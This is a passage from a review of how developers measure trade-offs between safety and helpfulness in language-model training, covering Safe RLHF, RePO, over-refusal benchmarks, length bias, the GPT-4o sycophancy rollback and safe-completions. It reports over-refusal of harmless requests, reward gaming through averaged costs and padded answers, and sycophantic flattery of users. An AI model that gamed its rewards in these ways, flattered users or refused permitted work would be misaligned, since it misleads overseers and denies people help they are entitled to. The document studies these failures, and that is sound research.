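The result is weaker evidence that fixed weights are inherently worse. In theory, the best policy under a limit on average cost is also the best policy for some fixed weight, the one the adjustable weight settles on. So Safe RLHF's advantage more likely comes from finding a weight that the sweep skipped, or from changing the weight during training, than from reaching a result no fixed weight could produce.

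*Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) supports the practical case for adjusting the weight, with an experiment on models that read both images and text. With a fixed weight, results depended heavily on the value chosen, and extreme values sometimes made the model produce gibberish. When training could adjust the weight, win rates for both qualities stayed near 70% regardless of the initial value.

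### Elo scores over three rounds

Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of Safe RLHF, collecting new ratings each time and adding prompts that researchers had used to try to provoke harmful answers. The table shows the total change in Elo from the starting model to the last one, and the win rate each change implies on the standard Elo scale.

| Rater | Helpfulness | Implied win rate | Harmlessness | Implied win rate |
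|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | +364 | 89% | +238 | 80% |
| GPT-4 | +245 | 80% | +268 | 82% |

Human and model raters both found large gains on both qualities, so the final model didn't sacrifice either one relative to where it started. They disagreed about which quality improved more. Dai and colleagues call the two evaluations almost consistent, which is fair for the direction of the changes but less so for their size, since the helpfulness estimates differ by 119 points. If the gains had been smaller, one kind of rater could easily have found a trade-off that the other didn't.

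The starting model also had plenty of room for improvement. Crowdworkers judged 53.1% of its responses harmful, compared with 2.5% of the final model's. These absolute figures are needed because the Elo scores would fit a fall from 5% to 0.2% equally well.

The two qualities improved at different rates across the three rounds. Dai and colleagues plotted the reward and cost of individual responses from each model. After the first round, the responses shifted toward lower cost, and after the second, fewer scored as harmful. In the third, they shifted toward higher reward while most remained harmless. The plot is less independent than the human ratings, because the models that scored the responses were trained on preference data collected in the same three rounds.

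### Averages that hide unsafe answers

A limit on average cost allows what Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call safety compensation in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. Suppose a model answers two prompts, with costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, which satisfies a limit of zero even though the second answer is unsafe. Peng and colleagues argue that training can produce needlessly restrictive answers to some prompts that offset unsafe answers to others. This is compensatory gaming within a single component, and a chart of average safety wouldn't reveal it.

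The proposed remedy, RePO, replaces each negative cost with zero before averaging. The two answers then count as 0 and 5, the average is 2.5, and the model is over the limit. If a response is already safe, training rewards only its helpfulness, not extra caution. If a response is unsafe, training also applies a penalty whose weight grows as violations continue, up to a maximum.

The next table compares RePO with Safe RLHF on two small models. The cost limit is zero, and a response counts as safe if its own cost is zero or less.

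| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Safe responses | Change in average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% | |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | +1.01 |
| Llama3.2-3B | None | 7.51 | 41.6% | |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | −1.20 |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | +0.16 |

The Llama model trained with Safe RLHF is the clearest example of the problem. Its average cost is almost 7 points below the limit, yet 23% of its responses are unsafe by the same cost model. Peng and colleagues also started training from a model whose average cost was already under the limit, although nearly half its responses were unsafe. Training with a limit on the average made it no safer, while RePO reduced the number of unsafe responses. In further runs with five random seeds, Safe RLHF left about a third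 of each batch unsafe near the end of training, while RePO left only a few responses unsafe.

There is strong evidence that averages can hide unsafe answers, but weaker evidence that RePO's whole advantage comes from how it treats negative costs. Peng and colleagues describe the comparison as an ablation, but their Llama run with RePO used a learning rate 2.5 times as high as the Safe RLHF run, and their Alpaca comparison used a Safe RLHF model that Dai and colleagues had already released. The cost model that scored the responses in the table was also used in training. GPT-4, a more independent judge, rated 68.6% of the RePO Llama model's responses safe on a different and mostly malicious set of prompts, compared with 45.9% for Safe RLHF.

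The claim about needless restriction has less support. The main results count unsafe responses but not needlessly restrictive ones, and the only sign of less restriction is that average reward rose slightly instead of falling. A very negative cost doesn't identify an overcautious answer, because a good answer to an innocent question can also score −10. Just adding innocent questions to the test set could bring a model's average cost under the limit. To find both kinds of error, an evaluator needs to report the share of unsafe answers to harmful requests and, separately, the helpfulness of answers to harmless ones.

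Setting negative costs to zero only partly solves the problem of averaging. One response with a cost of 10 adds as much to the total violation as a hundred responses with costs of 0.1 each, though a developer would handle the two cases very differently. The share of responses over the limit distinguishes these cases, and the highest costs show how bad the worst responses are.

### What a refusal earns

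Harmlessness scores also depend on what the rating instructions say about refusals. In the harm sessions of Anthropic's first study, raters picked the worse of two responses, so a curt refusal could do well just by being the less harmful one. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) changed the instruction. When two responses were similarly harmless, raters had to prefer the more open and thoughtful one to the more evasive one. Under the new instruction, a model trained on the earlier kind of ratings lost harmlessness Elo late in training. The researchers suspected that it had become more evasive, which the old instruction would not have penalized.

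*Safe RLHF-V* goes further by fixing the score that its judge, GPT-4o, gives to bare refusals. Harmlessness runs from −3 to 3, and a refusal with no explanation or guidance always gets 0. A refusal with a brief reason can get 1, and the top two scores require detailed reasoning about how to avoid harm. A bare refusal also gets 0 on the helpfulness scale, which runs from 0 to 3 and ignores safety.

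These definitions can give opposite results for the same training. Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests. Before training, it gives 10 harmful answers that score −2 and 90 well-explained refusals that score 2. After training, it gives 100 bare refusals that score 0. The share of safe responses rises from 90% to 100%, while the average score on the *Safe RLHF-V* scale falls from 1.6 to 0. A developer needs both numbers to see that the harmful answers stopped and the refusals got worse.

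Penalizing bare refusals discourages a model from refusing everything to raise its safety score, but it also makes safety overlap with helpfulness. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to manipulate colleagues without being noticed. The model originally refused in one line. After training, it wrote a long answer that called manipulation unethical and recommended honest communication and teamwork. The published comparison rates the long answer both safer and more helpful. It may well be more useful to the person asking, but the refusal gave no harmful information either, so the higher safety score reflects the added advice.

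Under the instructions, the judge should not be influenced by length, but cannot give a brief response a high harmlessness score and must reserve the top helpfulness score for thorough responses. A model could so raise both scores by adding a lecture to every refusal. When two ratings reward the same feature, a rise in both is weaker evidence that the model did not trade one quality for the other. An evaluator can check for this by scoring the refusal separately from the explanation, or by counting refusals.

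### How recent evaluations differ

Sparrow's evaluation used paid raters, and Dai and colleagues used both crowdworkers and GPT-4. More recent evaluations often use only language models. Ji and colleagues had GPT-4o do all the comparisons for *Safe RLHF-V*, and Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of models in their medical study. Model judges make it affordable to rate more qualities on more prompts, and written scales define what each score should mean. But these judges often give their ratings for every quality in one reply, so an overall impression can influence all the scores.

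The number of test sets has also grown. *Safe RLHF-V* reports separate win rates for safety and helpfulness on five benchmarks, and its results show that these rates can depend heavily on the choice of prompts. One of its comparison models had been trained with an earlier method for reducing false descriptions of images. On the paper's own benchmark, this model won 56.2% of the safety comparisons with its starting model but only 11.0% of the helpfulness comparisons, which looks like a large loss of helpfulness for a small gain in safety. On another benchmark, it won 31.1% for safety and 14.2% for helpfulness, so it had become worse on both.

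Separate win rates can also show how much safety a balanced model gave up. On the paper's own benchmark, the Safe RLHF-V version of the same starting model won 57.9% of the safety comparisons and 77.0% of the helpfulness comparisons. A version trained on safety preferences alone won 95.7% for safety. Safe RLHF-V improved on the starting model in both qualities, but achieved only a small part of the safety gain that training on safety alone produced.

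The judge's instructions don't allow ties, which makes win rates harder to interpret when models often refuse. Two identical refusals deserve the same score, but the judge still has to name one as safer. If 40% of the pairs are identical refusals and the judge picks between them at random, a model that wins all the remaining comparisons gets a win rate of only about 80%. Publishing the judge's numerical scores alongside the win rates would show how many comparisons were really ties.

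Some evaluations still combine the qualities at the last step. Peng and colleagues measured reward and cost separately, but for the head-to-head comparisons they had GPT-4 give each response one overall score for harmlessness, helpfulness and detail. GPT-4 preferred the RePO version of Alpaca-7B on 67.6% of prompts and the starting model on 8.0%. Because the score prioritizes harmlessness, a model could achieve a similar result by becoming much safer and somewhat less helpful.

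## Counting refusals and measuring length

A developer can detect some trades without rating quality by counting refusals and measuring response length. Refusing is an easy way to earn a safety reward. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, set an answer's safety reward to 1 minus the highest harm score it got from a moderation tool. A refusal contains almost nothing harmful, so it scores close to 1 even if the request was innocent. A model can also earn rewards by changing the length of its responses. A longer response has more chances to satisfy a checklist, and a model can earn a brevity reward by skipping the work, as the model that gave nine-token mathematics answers did.

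### Separate rates for harmful and harmless requests

Suppose a developer tests two checkpoints on 500 harmful and 500 harmless requests.

| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 450 | 400 |
| Harmless requests refused | 50 | 100 |
| Overall refusal rate | 50% | 50% |
| Harmful requests answered | 10% | 20% |
| Harmless requests refused (over-refusal) | 10% | 20% |

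The overall refusal rate stays at 50%, but both error rates double. Each increase is about 4.5 standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain them.

The overall refusal rate also depends on the mix of requests. If only 1% of requests were harmful, as might be true in everyday use, the same two checkpoints would refuse 10.8% and 20.6% of all requests. The later one would look more cautious, even though it had become more willing to answer harmful requests.

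Separate refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests show how the model's behavior changed. If both rates rise, the model has become more cautious in general and may have become safer but less helpful. If both fall, it has become more permissive. A model that gets better at telling the two kinds of request apart refuses more of the harmful ones and fewer of the harmless ones. The model in the table instead refused fewer harmful requests and more harmless ones.

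The developer still needs to count the answers that contain harmful content, because the refusal rate on harmful requests does not measure safety. A model can respond to a harmful request with general information that helps nobody do harm, or it can apologize and then give the dangerous instructions. If all 50 additional answers in the table contained only harmless general information, safety would not have declined.

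### Harmless requests that look harmful

Models rarely refuse ordinary harmless requests, so tests of over-refusal use harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions of ten types, including figures of speech, violence in video games and the private details of fictional characters. It also contains 200 unsafe counterparts made with small edits, such as changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person." Without these, a model that answered everything would get a perfect score. An early Mistral model fully or partially refused only 1.6% of the safe questions, but it also complied with more of the unsafe ones than any other model tested.

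*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) automated the process to produce 80,000 prompts. One language model wrote harmful prompts and rewrote each as five harmless ones, and three other models voted on whether the results were safe. The benchmark also has a hard subset of about 1,000 prompts that several leading models refused, and 600 harmful prompts to detect models that answer everything. Cui and colleagues considered XSTest too easy by then, since Llama-3-70b answered nearly all of its safe questions properly.

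Across 32 models, those that refused a larger share of harmful prompts usually also refused a larger share of hard harmless prompts (rank correlation 0.89). Because this compares different models, it doesn't show that reducing one error in a given model must increase the other. Cui and colleagues also found that newer models tended to over-refuse less than their predecessors.

Cui and colleagues estimate that at most about 1.8% of the 80,000 prompts voted harmless, or roughly 1,400, were actually harmful. The share could be higher in the hard subset, because its prompts were chosen for being refused.

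Labels can also be wrong in the other direction. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a drop in the model's score on hateful content, which the company traced to requests to translate offensive text. Its policies allow such translations, so the answers were not violations. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) likewise counts any refusal of a harmless task, such as translation, as over-refusal, even when the text itself is harmful.

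### Detecting a refusal

*Measuring What Matters* (2025) describes three common ways to detect refusals: searching for stock phrases, running a classifier trained for the purpose, and asking a general-purpose language model. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) tested all three against human labels on 200 responses from 32 models. A search for 31 phrases such as "I cannot" found only 53 of the 94 refusals, and most of those it missed used indirect language. A fine-tuned judge found 87 but also flagged 13 responses that weren't refusals. GPT-4o had the highest accuracy, at 94.0%, compared with 90.0% for the fine-tuned judge and 77.5% for the phrase search. The two human annotators agreed with each other on 90.5% of the responses.

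Keyword matching does better on some models. Cui and colleagues found that its results differed from GPT-4's by only 2.4% for one model and 1.2% for another. It works best when a model always refuses in the same words. In the XSTest experiments, almost all of GPT-4's full refusals were some form of "Sorry, but I can't assist with that," while other models' were often long and varied.

A detector that misses the same share of refusals at every checkpoint will still show the right trend, but training can change that share by changing how a model phrases its refusals. Suppose a model refuses 100 of 500 harmless requests at both checkpoints, but uses a stock phrase in 90 of the refusals at the first and only 56 at the second. Keyword matching would show over-refusal falling from 18% to 11%, although the actual rate stayed at 20%. A developer can catch this by labeling a sample of responses from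 each checkpoint by hand.

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out that a classifier trained to detect harmful content is the wrong tool for measuring over-refusal, because it will correctly label the refusal of a harmless request as safe. When the researchers tried one, it usually found less over-refusal in fine-tuned models than keyword matching did.

Even careful raters disagree about partial refusals. Röttger and colleagues labeled every response by hand as a full refusal, a partial refusal or full compliance. When asked about ways to kill time at an airport, for example, Llama 2 declined to promote harmful activities but then suggested some pastimes. With its original system prompt (standing instructions from the developer), the model fully refused 12% of the questions with figures of speech and partially refused another 68%. A yes-or-no count would have put the refusal rate at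 12% or 80%, depending on whether partial refusals counted as refusals.

Researchers count refusals differently. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) counts a partial refusal as half a refusal, so a rate of 10% could mean that the model fully refused a tenth of the requests or partially refused a fifth. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts vague deflections as refusals, as well as answers that leave out the usable details of a harmful request. It labels requests for clarification ambiguous. Under its rules, a model that switches from refusing harmful requests to giving harmless partial answers keeps the same refusal rate. Rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare, and a developer should apply one written rule to all checkpoints.

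### OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) scored unsafe answers and over-refusals separately. They trained chat models at OpenAI on the sum of a helpfulness reward and a rule-based safety reward. A language model estimated the probability that a response had each of a list of features, such as refusing, apologizing or criticizing the user. The safety reward was a weighted sum of these probabilities, with different weights for requests the model should answer and requests it should refuse, so refusing a harmless request directly lowered the reward.

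They compared this model with one trained only for helpfulness and one trained on human safety ratings. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of responses without unsafe content and the share of harmless requests not refused.

| Training | Unsafe (human raters) | Over-refusal (human raters) | F1 | Unsafe (automated) | Over-refusal (automated) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 6.4% | 1.9% | 95.8 | 13.0% | 2.2% | 92.1 |
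| Human safety ratings | 0.0% | 15.3% | 91.7 | 1.0% | 15.6% | 91.1 |
| Rule-based rewards | 2.7% | 3.0% | 97.1 | 6.1% | 5.1% | 94.4 |

The separate rates matter because models that behave very differently can have similar F1 scores. The first two models' automated F1 scores are within one point of each other, although one model gave 13 times as many unsafe answers and the other refused seven times as many harmless requests.

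The rule-based model had the best F1 score, but it was less safe than the model trained on human ratings. Mu and colleagues call the two comparably safe, which is generous to the rule-based model. In their automated evaluation on 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, 4.0% of the rule-based model's responses contained disallowed content, compared with 0.2% of the other model's. The helpfulness-only model's rate was 31%, compared with 6.4% in the human evaluation. Most of the prompts in the human evaluation were harmless, and they apparently counted toward the safety score too, which would make every model look safer.

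The refusal rate also depended on the set of harmless prompts. The model trained on human ratings refused 15.6% of the harmless requests in OpenAI's own test set but only 4.5% of those from XSTest.

That model was already a corrected version. The first version had a "perfect" safety score but refused every harmless request in the test set. Mu and colleagues traced the problem to the ratings used to train the reward model. Only a third of the harmless requests came with an example of a refusal rated as bad, so the data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. Safety ratings made up only 1% of the reward model's training data, but this imbalance led it to score refusals of harmless requests almost as high as helpful answers. The team fixed the problem by adding a refusal rated as bad to every harmless request and retraining.

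### Newer results on over-refusal

Kim and Kumar (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to consider harmful interpretations of a request in its reasoning but still give a safe answer. They tried three ways of assigning the rewards. Answers to harmful prompts became equally safe in all three, so readers couldn't tell from the safety score alone which version had trained the model well. Helpfulness on harmless prompts declined in the two versions that applied one combined reward to the entire response, but not in the version that rewarded the reasoning and the answer separately.

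Helpfulness can fall without more refusals. Kim and Kumar attribute the decline in one of the two worse versions to harmful reasoning that had spread to ordinary requests. Counting refusals as well would show whether the model was declining more harmless requests or answering them badly.

Over-refusal is still common in newer kinds of models. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tested models that take spoken requests and found average over-refusal rates as high as 66.2%. The rates fell for every model when the researchers added a written description of the background, so some refusals probably came from missing context.

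### How much of a reward gain comes from length

A model that learns to write longer answers can raise its reward without improving answers of any given length. If the share of long answers grows from 20% to 80%, while short answers still average a reward of 0.4 and long ones 0.8, the overall average rises from 0.48 to 0.72.

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured this effect in models trained on learned reward models for helpfulness. They sorted responses from before and after training into 20-token length groups, calculated how much the reward changed within each group, and averaged the changes, weighted by group size.

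| Task | Mean length in tokens | Total reward gain | Gain at similar length | Share of total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering general questions | 100 → 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Answering technical questions | 203 → 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |
| Conversation | 59 → 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |

For general questions, almost all of the gain came from longer responses. In the first two tasks, few responses from before and after training were of similar length, so those estimates are less reliable. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together. The share of the gain not explained by length was then 15% for general questions, 57% for technical questions and 19% for conversation.

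They also trained models with a reward that depended only on length and was highest at a chosen target length. Simulated human raters preferred these models to the starting model 56%, 59% and 64% of the time on the three tasks. Models trained on the full reward won 58%, 58% and 63% of the time. Any preference the raters had for longer answers can't fully explain these results. On general questions, the model trained for length averaged only 118 tokens, while choosing the longest of eight responses from the starting model gave an average of 141 tokens but a win rate of 48%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty kept the model from padding its answers with repetition, so it learned to write more descriptive ones.

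The benefit may not last with longer training. Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, also rewarded length alone, with no target length, and scored the outputs with a separate, much larger reward model that was not used in training. These scores rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then fell steadily. Singhal and colleagues trained for at most 400 steps.

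### Comparing answers of equal length

*ODIN* (2024) proposes plotting each trained model's score against its average response length. A model with a higher score and longer answers may simply be further along the same curve as the others. A higher score at the same length is stronger evidence of improvement. The researchers used this plot to compare training methods across many settings, and chose models with similar average lengths for their human evaluation.

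ODIN also tested reward models separately on pairs in which human raters had preferred the longer response and pairs in which they had preferred the shorter one. A standard reward model picked the preferred response 86.8% of the time in the first case and 39.3% in the second, which is worse than chance. Its overall accuracy of 70.1% hid the problem because the preferred response was longer in 66% of the pairs. A developer can run this test before training. ODIN's own reward model separates length from quality and discards the length score. This reduced the bias but left much of it in place, with accuracies of 82.4% and 45.4%.

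Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, used a statistical adjustment instead. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which a judge compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. They fitted a regression to the judge's choices:

P(model preferred) = logistic(model term + length term + instruction term)

The length term depends on the difference in length between the two answers, and the instruction term depends on how hard each prompt is. Setting the length term to zero gives an estimate of how often the judge would have preferred the model if its answers had been the same length as the baseline's.

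The adjustment made the benchmark much harder to manipulate. When Dubois and colleagues told one GPT-4 model to be concise or detailed, its unadjusted win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, but its adjusted rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The adjustment also raised the ranking's correlation with votes from users of a public chatbot comparison site from 0.94 to 0.98.

Adjusting win rates for length created a new way to cheat. Dubois and colleagues cut most of a GPT-4 model's answers to a few characters and kept only the best ones whole. The regression attributed the losses to length, which raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. A change to the fitting procedure reduced this to 12.2%. The adjustment also assumes that equal length is the right comparison, so a model that leaves out necessary information may get credit for what it would have written in a longer answer.

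### Length-adjusted scores in 2026

Developers now apply a simpler correction to HealthBench, the test of medical conversations, and to HealthBench Professional, a version for clinicians' questions. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives the formula:

Adjusted score = raw score − c × (length in characters − 2,000)

In its system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI adjusts HealthBench scores for answer length. An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score, longer ones lose points and shorter ones gain them. The penalty per 500 characters is 1.47 points on HealthBench Professional, 2.99 on HealthBench and 3.92 on HealthBench's hard subset. OpenAI estimated these penalties by running several of its models at different levels of verbosity.

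| Model | Mean length in characters | Raw score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2,645 | 60.7 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,275 | 55.7 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |

GPT-5.1 has the highest raw score and the lowest adjusted one. On HealthBench Professional, GPT-5.5 kept most of its lead over GPT-5.4, scoring 5.3 points higher before the adjustment and 3.7 after it.

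The size of the length penalty can determine whether training appears to have helped. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports that medical fine-tuning raised a 70-billion-parameter model's HealthBench score by 10.0 points and made its answers 1,810 characters longer. With a penalty of 1.47 points per 500 characters, the gain shrinks to 4.6 points. OpenAI uses that penalty for HealthBench Professional, but for HealthBench it uses 2.99, which would subtract 10.8 points and turn the gain into a small loss. Neither result is clearly right, because the study's grader may reward length more or less than OpenAI's does. Developers should estimate the penalty with their own grader and report the raw score and the length alongside the adjusted score.

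The reference length is also a choice. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) uses the median length of responses from the ten models it tests, which is 1,151 characters for one group of questions. Adding a few wordy models could raise that median and reduce the length penalty for every model. The benchmark scores any answer with a critical safety error as zero, so brevity can't make up for such an error.

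When a score includes a length penalty, developers can raise it by adjusting the length of answers. *MDIA* (2026), a system of cooperating models for medical questions, was instructed to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters. Its average answer shrank from 4,383 characters to 2,789, and that reduction alone adds 4.7 points on HealthBench Professional. In earlier results, answers under 2,000 characters had the lowest average rubric score, 0.47, compared with 0.68 for those between 2,000 and 3,000, because the shortest answers left out required content.

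A length adjustment can't identify the cause of a loss in quality, because a model can trade one quality for another by changing the length of its responses even when length isn't the cause of the trade. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, making the medical answers 42% shorter did not restore their appropriateness. A sharp change in length is a good reason to read some of the responses and repeat the run with a length limit. If quality doesn't recover under the limit, the developer should look for the cause in the reward.

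### When the count stays the same

A steady refusal rate can hide a change in which requests the model refuses. Suppose a model gets 500 harmless requests at each of two checkpoints. At the first, it refuses 50 questions about fictional characters. At the second, it answers those but refuses 50 questions about medicine doses. The over-refusal rate is 10% both times, though most users would be worse off. If both checkpoints get the same requests, the developer can catch this by counting how many changed from answered to refused and how many changed from refused to answered.

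Most of a model's refusals can come from one type of question. GPT-4 fully refused only 6.4% of XSTest's safe questions, but 13 of the 16 refusals were to questions about the private details of fictional characters. A model's overall refusal rate can also fall while its rate on one type of question stays high. Removing Llama 2's original system prompt cut its full refusals from 38% to 14%, but the model still fully refused 60% of the questions that put violent or criminal-sounding acts in a safe context, such as a video game.

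Average length has the same weakness. A model that always writes 2,000 characters and one that alternates between 500 and 3,500 have the same mean, and the HealthBench formula deducts no points from either on average. The second model may give its shortest answers to the questions that need the most detail, so a developer should also compare lengths by type of request.

*Cura 1T* (2026) describes a medical model whose developers used a breakdown of this kind to reject a round of training. The round raised the model's score from 0.503 to 0.601 on HealthBench Professional and from 0.222 to 0.332 on the hard subset of HealthBench, but scores fell by 0.252 and 0.508 on what the developers call the degraded subset. Some of that decline may have been chance if they chose the subset because its scores had dropped. They then removed template text from the training data, added cleaner examples and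 trained for less time, and the benchmark scores rose to 0.634 and 0.372.

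## What developers of released models report

Companies seldom publish the component scores from training their released models. Outsiders have to rely on system cards (documents in which a developer describes a model and its pre-release tests), a few research papers, and occasional accounts of failures.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, April 25. In response to the model's behavior, it changed the system prompt on Sunday and began a full return to the previous version on Monday.

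In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short statement from the following days, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It published a longer explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on May 2. When OpenAI chooses its reward signals, it considers whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its published rules for model behavior (the Model Spec), and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and included changes meant to make better use of memory and newer data.

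Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says user feedback probably amplified the problem, because people sometimes favor agreeable answers.

A primary signal can lose influence even if nobody lowers its weight. Under GRPO, adding a second, independent reward with twice the standard deviation would cut the first reward's correlation with the advantage from 1 to 0.45. OpenAI's account doesn't give the algorithm, the weights or what the primary signal measured, so the calculation shows only that its explanation is plausible.

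Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations on fixed sets of prompts, and the results generally looked good, including those on behavior. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers reported that its behavior "felt" slightly off, but no one explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but it had no release test for sycophancy. It weighed the testers' unease against the positive results and released the update.

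The user trial was weaker evidence than it seemed because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback the update had added to the reward. Training on approval should raise approval whether or not the answers are honest, so the trial was not a held-out measure of that reward component. The expert testers were more independent because they judged the model by their own understanding of the Model Spec.

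After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems in areas such as hallucination, deception and personality, even if the evidence is qualitative and the user trials look good. It promised to give hands-on testing more weight and planned to let volunteers test some releases early.

The episode is strong evidence that a model can do well in a developer's tests and please trial users while getting worse by the developer's own rules, since the Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy. It is weaker evidence of compensatory gaming because, without a curve for each reward component, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the primary reward fell as the feedback reward rose. A training log would have shown such a fall, but if both rewards rose, only a separate test of sycophancy could have exposed the problem.

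OpenAI also doesn't report a comparison run without the thumbs signal, so how much the new reward contributed remains uncertain. The company calls its explanation an early assessment. It found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory increased it broadly.

### Safety multiplied by helpfulness

OpenAI has published more about the safety reward for GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. Earlier models such as o3 had learned to comply or refuse based on the user's apparent intent. In one example, o3 received two requests for the same details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge. It fully answered the one that read like an engineering question and refused the blunter one. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that judges the model's answer instead of the user's apparent intent.

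One reward model scores the answer's safety, s, from 0 for a severe violation to 1 for full compliance with the policy. Another scores its helpfulness, h, from 0 to 1. The final reward is their product:

r = h × s

A response can count as helpful if it does what the user asked, or if it explains a refusal well and offers safe alternatives. The invented scores below show how the product differs from an equally weighted average.

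| Response to a risky request | Safety | Helpfulness | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete and clearly dangerous | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Bare refusal | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with useful alternatives | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Detailed, with a borderline violation | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.63 |

Multiplying the safety and helpfulness scores gives a low reward to both dangerous answers and bare refusals. But a borderline violation can still score slightly higher than a safe refusal, because its extra helpfulness more than makes up for the lost safety. Developers who use the product still need to log both scores.

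Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. The first pair, used in a controlled experiment, differed only in their safety training. The second pair, GPT-5 Thinking and o3, also differed in many other ways. Both comparisons used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, sorted into benign, malicious and dual-use (the intent was unclear and the answer could be misused). A language model graded each answer as safe or unsafe and rated the helpfulness of the safe ones from 1 to 4.

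In the controlled experiment, the new method improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same on benign and malicious ones. Helpfulness rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than a point on malicious ones. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, and it was more helpful on all three kinds of prompt.

Leaving unsafe answers out of the helpfulness average can distort such comparisons. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 dual-use prompts safely and 20 unsafely, and the safe answers average 3.5 for helpfulness. After training, it answers the first 80 as before and gives safe but limited answers to the other 20, each scoring 2. Average helpfulness falls to 3.2, although none of the original safe answers got worse. In cases like this, the bias lowers the safer model's score, which makes the reported gains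 on dual-use prompts more convincing.

The gain on malicious prompts partly reflects how the scale scores refusals. A bare refusal scores 1, while a refusal with safety education scores 2 and one with concrete alternatives can score 3. Because training rewarded these additions, a one-point gain could come entirely from including them in refusals.

Human reviewers provided a more independent check. For each of 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior, three to five reviewers compared two anonymous answers without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated each answer's safety and chose the more helpful one, with ties allowed.

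| Model | Safety training | Answers rated safe | Chosen as more helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled experiment | Refusal | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled experiment | Safe-completion | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | Refusal | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | Safe-completion | 90% | 56% |

The controlled pair is the best evidence that the method itself avoided trading safety against helpfulness. But it compares only finished models, so it can't show whether either score dipped during training. The improvement also wasn't universal, since the automatic grader scored safety slightly lower on malicious requests about illicit behavior in the controlled experiment. Yuan and colleagues think these additional failures were probably less severe.

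They also graded the severity of unsafe answers. On prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers posed moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. A count of unsafe answers alone would not show that difference. Comparisons with OpenAI's older safety results are less reliable because the company changed its policy on illicit behavior to permit some general information that models previously had to withhold.

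### Harmful and harmless requests in system cards

Anthropic's system cards report both how often a model responds harmlessly to harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the company reported that the share of harmless responses to harmful requests had risen to 99.78%. The model refused 0.23% of harmless requests, up from 0.13% for Opus 4.1, the previous Opus model.

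In that case, more safety did come with more over-refusal. Opus 4.5 refused 100 more of every 100,000 harmless requests than Opus 4.1 did, mostly on sensitive subjects such as chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. Most designers would probably accept that increase if the safety gain was real. The increase looks larger when the baseline is Sonnet 4.5, a smaller and more recent model than Opus 4.1, which refused only 0.05% of harmless requests. Opus 4.5's over-refusal rate was 4.6 times that of Sonnet 4.5, compared with 1.8 times that of Opus 4.1.

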